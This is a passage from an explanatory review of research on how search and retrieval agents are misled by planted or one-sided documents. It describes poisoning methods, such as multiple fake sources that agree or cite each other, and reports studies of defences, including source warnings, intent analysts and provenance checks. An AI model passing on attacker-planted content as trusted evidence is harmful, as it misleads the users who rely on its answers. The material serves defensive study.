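Similar instructions do make false text less effective. In their tests of search agents, Chen and colleagues instructed three models to scrutinise sources, compare them with each other and look for hidden commands. They based the prompt on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice. The share of cases in which fabricated pages got a recommendation fell from 31.4 to 24.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent for MiniMax-M2.7.

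Schlichtkrull found a smaller effect with Grok 3, whose official prompt includes advice such as "do not blindly trust sources". The model passed on 65 percent of the misleading texts in his test with that advice and 70 percent without it, a difference of three texts out of 60. With a plain prompt it passed on 91.7 percent, so the rest of the official prompt helped much more than the advice did.

Scepticism does little to correct for one-sided text when the text is true. A sceptical reader asks whether a claim is plausible and whether anything contradicts it. Document G in the car-ban example, about the danger to pedestrians, passes both tests. If the model became more cautious about every document, it would discount both sides. For example, if it gave each of the five documents half its usual weight, the total weight would still be four to one in favour of a ban, so the answer might sound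 less confident but would lean the same way.

To correct the slant, the model would have to check for bias in how the documents were selected, rather than for false sentences, and infer what a fair set would have contained.

### Five steps for an agent

Schlichtkrull proposes that AI agents, which search and act on a user's behalf, should work like human fact-checkers. His procedure has five steps: choose claims, gather evidence, examine the source, weigh the evidence and report to the user. He designed it mainly for false claims, so most of the steps must change to handle omissions.

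Agents have to choose which claims to check because finding evidence takes time and money. Schlichtkrull suggests that they accept or reject some claims after cheaper checks, for instance when little is at stake or a claim is very likely to be accurate. An agent doing this would accept a one-sided document, because nearly all its claims are very likely to be accurate. To find omissions, an agent would have to choose questions to investigate rather than claims to check, and investigate any question that is contested, even if the documents look harmless.

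Schlichtkrull recommends that agents consult databases of published fact-checks when gathering evidence, because misleading claims tend to recur. But an accurate document contains nothing to refute, so the agent needs to search for what the document leaves out, such as how a ban would affect people who depend on cars.

Checking the source requires the least change. Schlichtkrull showed in earlier work that a system can automatically gather evidence about a publisher's credibility through a second round of retrieval. Such a check could show that a publisher campaigns for car-free cities, without claiming that it has published anything false. The model could then take into account that the publisher's pages probably leave out the other side. This works if a campaign group signs its pages, but not if it posts them under thirty invented names with no history.

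The agent then has to weigh the evidence and decide whether to believe the claim. An accurate but selective claim needs its own verdict, because calling it "true" approves it and calling it "false" is wrong. Models seem to underuse such verdicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a test in which models judged claims against evidence supplied in the prompt. They could choose "conflicting" for several kinds of claim, including those that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression. The prompt specifically told them not to treat such a misleading claim as refuted, but they still underused the verdicts that neither support nor refute a claim.

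An agent should tell the user which sources it trusted and why. Schlichtkrull identifies several kinds of explanation that researchers have neglected, including why a system retrieved one document and not another. For one-sided text, explaining the retrieval would be more useful than explaining why a claim is true, because the slant comes from the selection.

### Fact-checks and source warnings

Schlichtkrull tested fact-checks and source warnings on 19 models. He used 60 scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Claude Opus 4 drafted the scenarios, and he edited them to make them more plausible. Each model received a user's task and a text it had supposedly found during its research, and had to say whether it should pass the text on, yes or no. One text promoted an investment scheme with consistent monthly returns of 8 to 12 percent.

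He repeated the test with a sentence refuting the text, a critical account of its source, or both. The table shows the share of texts that the models passed on. The averages weight each model equally.

| What the model received | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 62% | 98% | 89% |
| Text and fact-check | 3% | 77% | 39% |
| Text and source warning | 0% | 50% | 15% |
| Text, fact-check and source warning | 0% | 32% | 5% |

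The source warning helped more than the fact-check for all 19 models. This is encouraging for the defence against one-sided text, because a warning about a publisher can still apply when the document is accurate and there is nothing to refute.

However, applying the result to true material is an inference. Schlichtkrull does not count how many scenarios used true but partial information, but there were probably few, since he wrote a sentence refuting the text in every scenario. The models also received better help than they would likely get in practice. Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated fact-checkers correctly verify only 60 to 65 percent of real claims. He also supplied the source warnings, so the experiment shows that models can use a warning but not that they can identify an unreliable source themselves.

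The test contained no honest texts with honest warnings attached, so a model that rejected every text that carried a warning would have scored perfectly, and some models may have done nearly that. Rejecting a one-sided document is also often the wrong response. A fair answer would include the campaign group's arguments about noise and collisions alongside the other side's.

Schlichtkrull also found no sign that larger models were better at judging sources. With the fact-check alone, the smallest Llama model passed along 3.3 percent of the texts and the largest passed along 20 percent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the systems now in use.

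### When the model does the searching

An agent that runs its own searches could look for the missing evidence, but searching more did not reliably protect the agents Chen and colleagues tested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times per case on average and recommended the planted brand in 9.1 percent of attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 2.3 times and never recommended it. Chen and colleagues report that Claude flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched 1.4 times and seems to have relied more on its training.

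The weaker models recommended the brand more often when several seemingly independent sources agreed. Gemini 3 Flash recommended it in 39 percent of cases with one planted source, 55 percent with two that seemed unrelated, and 77 percent with three. Repeating a single source up to three times made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the planted pages in the results.

Pages could be even more convincing when they cited each other. In one condition, a review cited an official-looking page and a forum post cited both. This led to a recommendation in 37 percent of cases on average across the thirteen models, compared with 25 percent for three pages that agreed without citing each other. The whole chain depended on one invented source, but the models often seem to have treated the citations as confirmation. Simulating several viewpoints is not a reliable safeguard either. *Deep-Research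 Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that a research agent that simulates a conversation between different experts still usually cited planted text once it had retrieved it.

A model is also a poor judge of its own answer once it has accepted planted evidence. Chen and colleagues asked the models to rate the credibility of their answers about consumer technology from 0 to 1. The models gave their own answers an average of 0.61 when those answers recommended the planted brand, while GPT-5.4-mini, which was not told whether there had been an attack, gave the same answers 0.30. For answers that resisted the attack, the averages were 0.80 and 0.75. An operator who wants to check answers should therefore probably use a different model.

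Some attacks that seemed to fail still changed the answer. When the planted pages cited each other, 15 percent of the answers that did not recommend the brand moved at least 0.3 towards the attacker's goal on a scale from 0 to 1. This shift is more like the effect of stance poisoning than an outright recommendation is, and a test that counts only recommendations would miss it.

A model that resists manipulation on one task may not resist it on another. GPT-5.4-mini almost never recommended a planted brand, but it accepted fabricated add-ons for AI agents in 17 of 18 cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none.

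Chen and colleagues fabricated all the planted content, so none of these rates applies directly to accurate documents. They expect the same weakness to affect questions of opinion, where there is no correct answer to compare with, but they did not test any.

### Asking what a document is meant to make readers believe

Another approach is to ask about a document's purpose instead of its accuracy. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call their version Deceptive Intent Shielding. Before the main model reads a piece of evidence, a separate analyst model describes what the evidence seems intended to make people believe. The system places this description before the evidence as a warning, which might point out selective citation or a misleading frame.

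Wan and colleagues tested the method on false claims with fabricated but plausible evidence. Their collection contains 4,800 cases in eight subject areas, with three levels of difficulty. The hardest claims stay close to a real news article but change its logic slightly or omit important context. The main model rated each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief).

These are GPT-5's average ratings for the hardest claims:

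| What GPT-5 received | Belief in the false claim | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 1.94 | – |
| Claim and fabricated evidence | 3.91 | – |
| The same, with a warning from GPT-4.1 | 2.81 | 56% |
| The same, with a warning from GPT-5 | 3.37 | 27% |
| The same, with a warning from Qwen2.5-72B | 3.51 | 20% |

The last column compares each reduction with the 1.97 points that the evidence added. Across four main models, GPT-4.1's warnings lowered the belief scores by an average of 31.8 percent, and Qwen2.5-72B's by 11 percent. GPT-4.1 had also written the fabricated evidence, and Wan and colleagues suggest that a model may be especially good at detecting patterns like its own. A defender usually won't know which model an attacker used, so the smaller reductions are a better guide to how well the method would work.

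Letting the main model reason for longer did not replace the analyst. Given the fabricated evidence and no warning, Qwen-turbo rated the hardest claims at 4.05 when it reasoned step by step and 3.36 when it did not. Wan and colleagues think reasoning models may put too much weight on whether the evidence is self-consistent. Accurate one-sided documents are also self-consistent, so longer reasoning might not help with them either.

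It is also doubtful that the analyst detects deception. To show that intent is recognisable, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the fabricated evidence, and it classified about 99 percent as directly or indirectly supporting the claim. But honest evidence supports claims too. According to Promptfoo's *Sophisticated Deception Induces Misbelief*, an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, the analyst's instructions call for a warning if the evidence "implies that the claim is true or has an implicit intent", a condition that a sound trial report would also meet. The main experiments used only fabricated evidence for false claims, so they do not measure how often the analyst would raise a false alarm.

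For the car ban, the analyst might attach a warning to all five documents, because each supports one side. The generator would then discount them all equally, leaving the four-to-one ratio intact. The analyst's descriptions might be more useful than its warnings. If it describes four documents as arguing for a ban and one as arguing against it, the generator can detect that the set is lopsided. The analyst would then be acting as a stance classifier that uses a lot of compute, because it needs a language model call for each document.

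### Searching for the missing side

A model could also reverse the question and search again. After retrieving four documents for a car ban and one against, it would search for reasons not to ban cars. Document E, about plumbers and removal firms, is still in the knowledge base, so this search should find it. Unlike a quota, the search doesn't require the model to give both sides equal space. On the HPV vaccine, the model could read the reports of fatigue and still conclude that the vaccine is safe.

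This check requires at least one more search and a longer prompt for every question the model treats as contested. The model may also give the new material too much weight, which would create the same false balance as a quota. Neither Schlichtkrull nor Wu and Saxena tested such a search, so there is no measurement of how well models would handle the results.

The search can also fail because the model doesn't know what to look for. Someone who has read about two favourable drug trials can easily search for unfavourable ones, but a notice about the hours when cars may not enter the centre gives less reason to search for a missing exemption for disabled drivers. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, researchers could judge omissions in news previews because the full article showed what was missing, whereas the car notice has no full article to compare it with.

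When no other coverage is available, a language model can try to simulate it. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* explored this option for detecting misinformation. A model could similarly use what it learned in training to write out the case against a ban, but it might invent facts or reproduce its own slant.

### Recognising documents with a common origin

Chen and colleagues argue that systems should track where documents come from and check whether sources that agree are independent. Their results suggest that if Gemini 3 Flash had treated the three planted sources as one, it might still have recommended the brand about 39 percent of the time, the rate for a single source, down from 77 percent.

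The gain might be smaller for the car ban. Suppose the system finds that one group wrote both F and G, and gives them a single place among the five. The free place goes to the next document in the ranking, D, which is neutral. The set now has three places for the ban, one against and one neutral, instead of four for and one against. It still leans towards the ban, partly because A and C are genuine documents that also support it.

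To find a common origin, the system needs the documents' authors, owners, publication dates and citations, and has to compare documents across the whole set. Many pipelines discard some of this information early. The check will miss a group that hides its connections well, as the operators of Dark Clark did. It can also link documents wrongly, for instance when health authorities separately review the same large vaccine trial and then cite it.

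### Showing readers who published the documents

An operator can leave some of the judgement to readers by showing them who published the source for each point, whether that publisher campaigns on the subject, and that four of the five documents favour a ban. Readers could then weigh the answer as they would a leaflet from a known group. Adding the names takes little computation, but someone has to keep the publisher's details attached to each document and maintain accurate descriptions of thousands of publishers.

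This measure doesn't work at all if the names are false, and people may not read the labels even when they are correct. Schlichtkrull cites research in which explanations reduced people's over-reliance on an AI system, but only if the explanations were easy to understand. A long list of sources under an answer probably isn't easy to understand, but a short sentence about how balanced the documents are might be.

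Source labels can also lead readers, or the model, to dismiss a sound argument because of who made it. Schlichtkrull warns that credibility judgements carry biases and can exclude marginalised people, and he cites a study in which journalists found claims from men more credible than claims from women. In the car-ban example, the only remaining argument against a ban concerns disabled visitors. If it came from a small local group with no reputation, a system that favoured established publishers might remove the argument.
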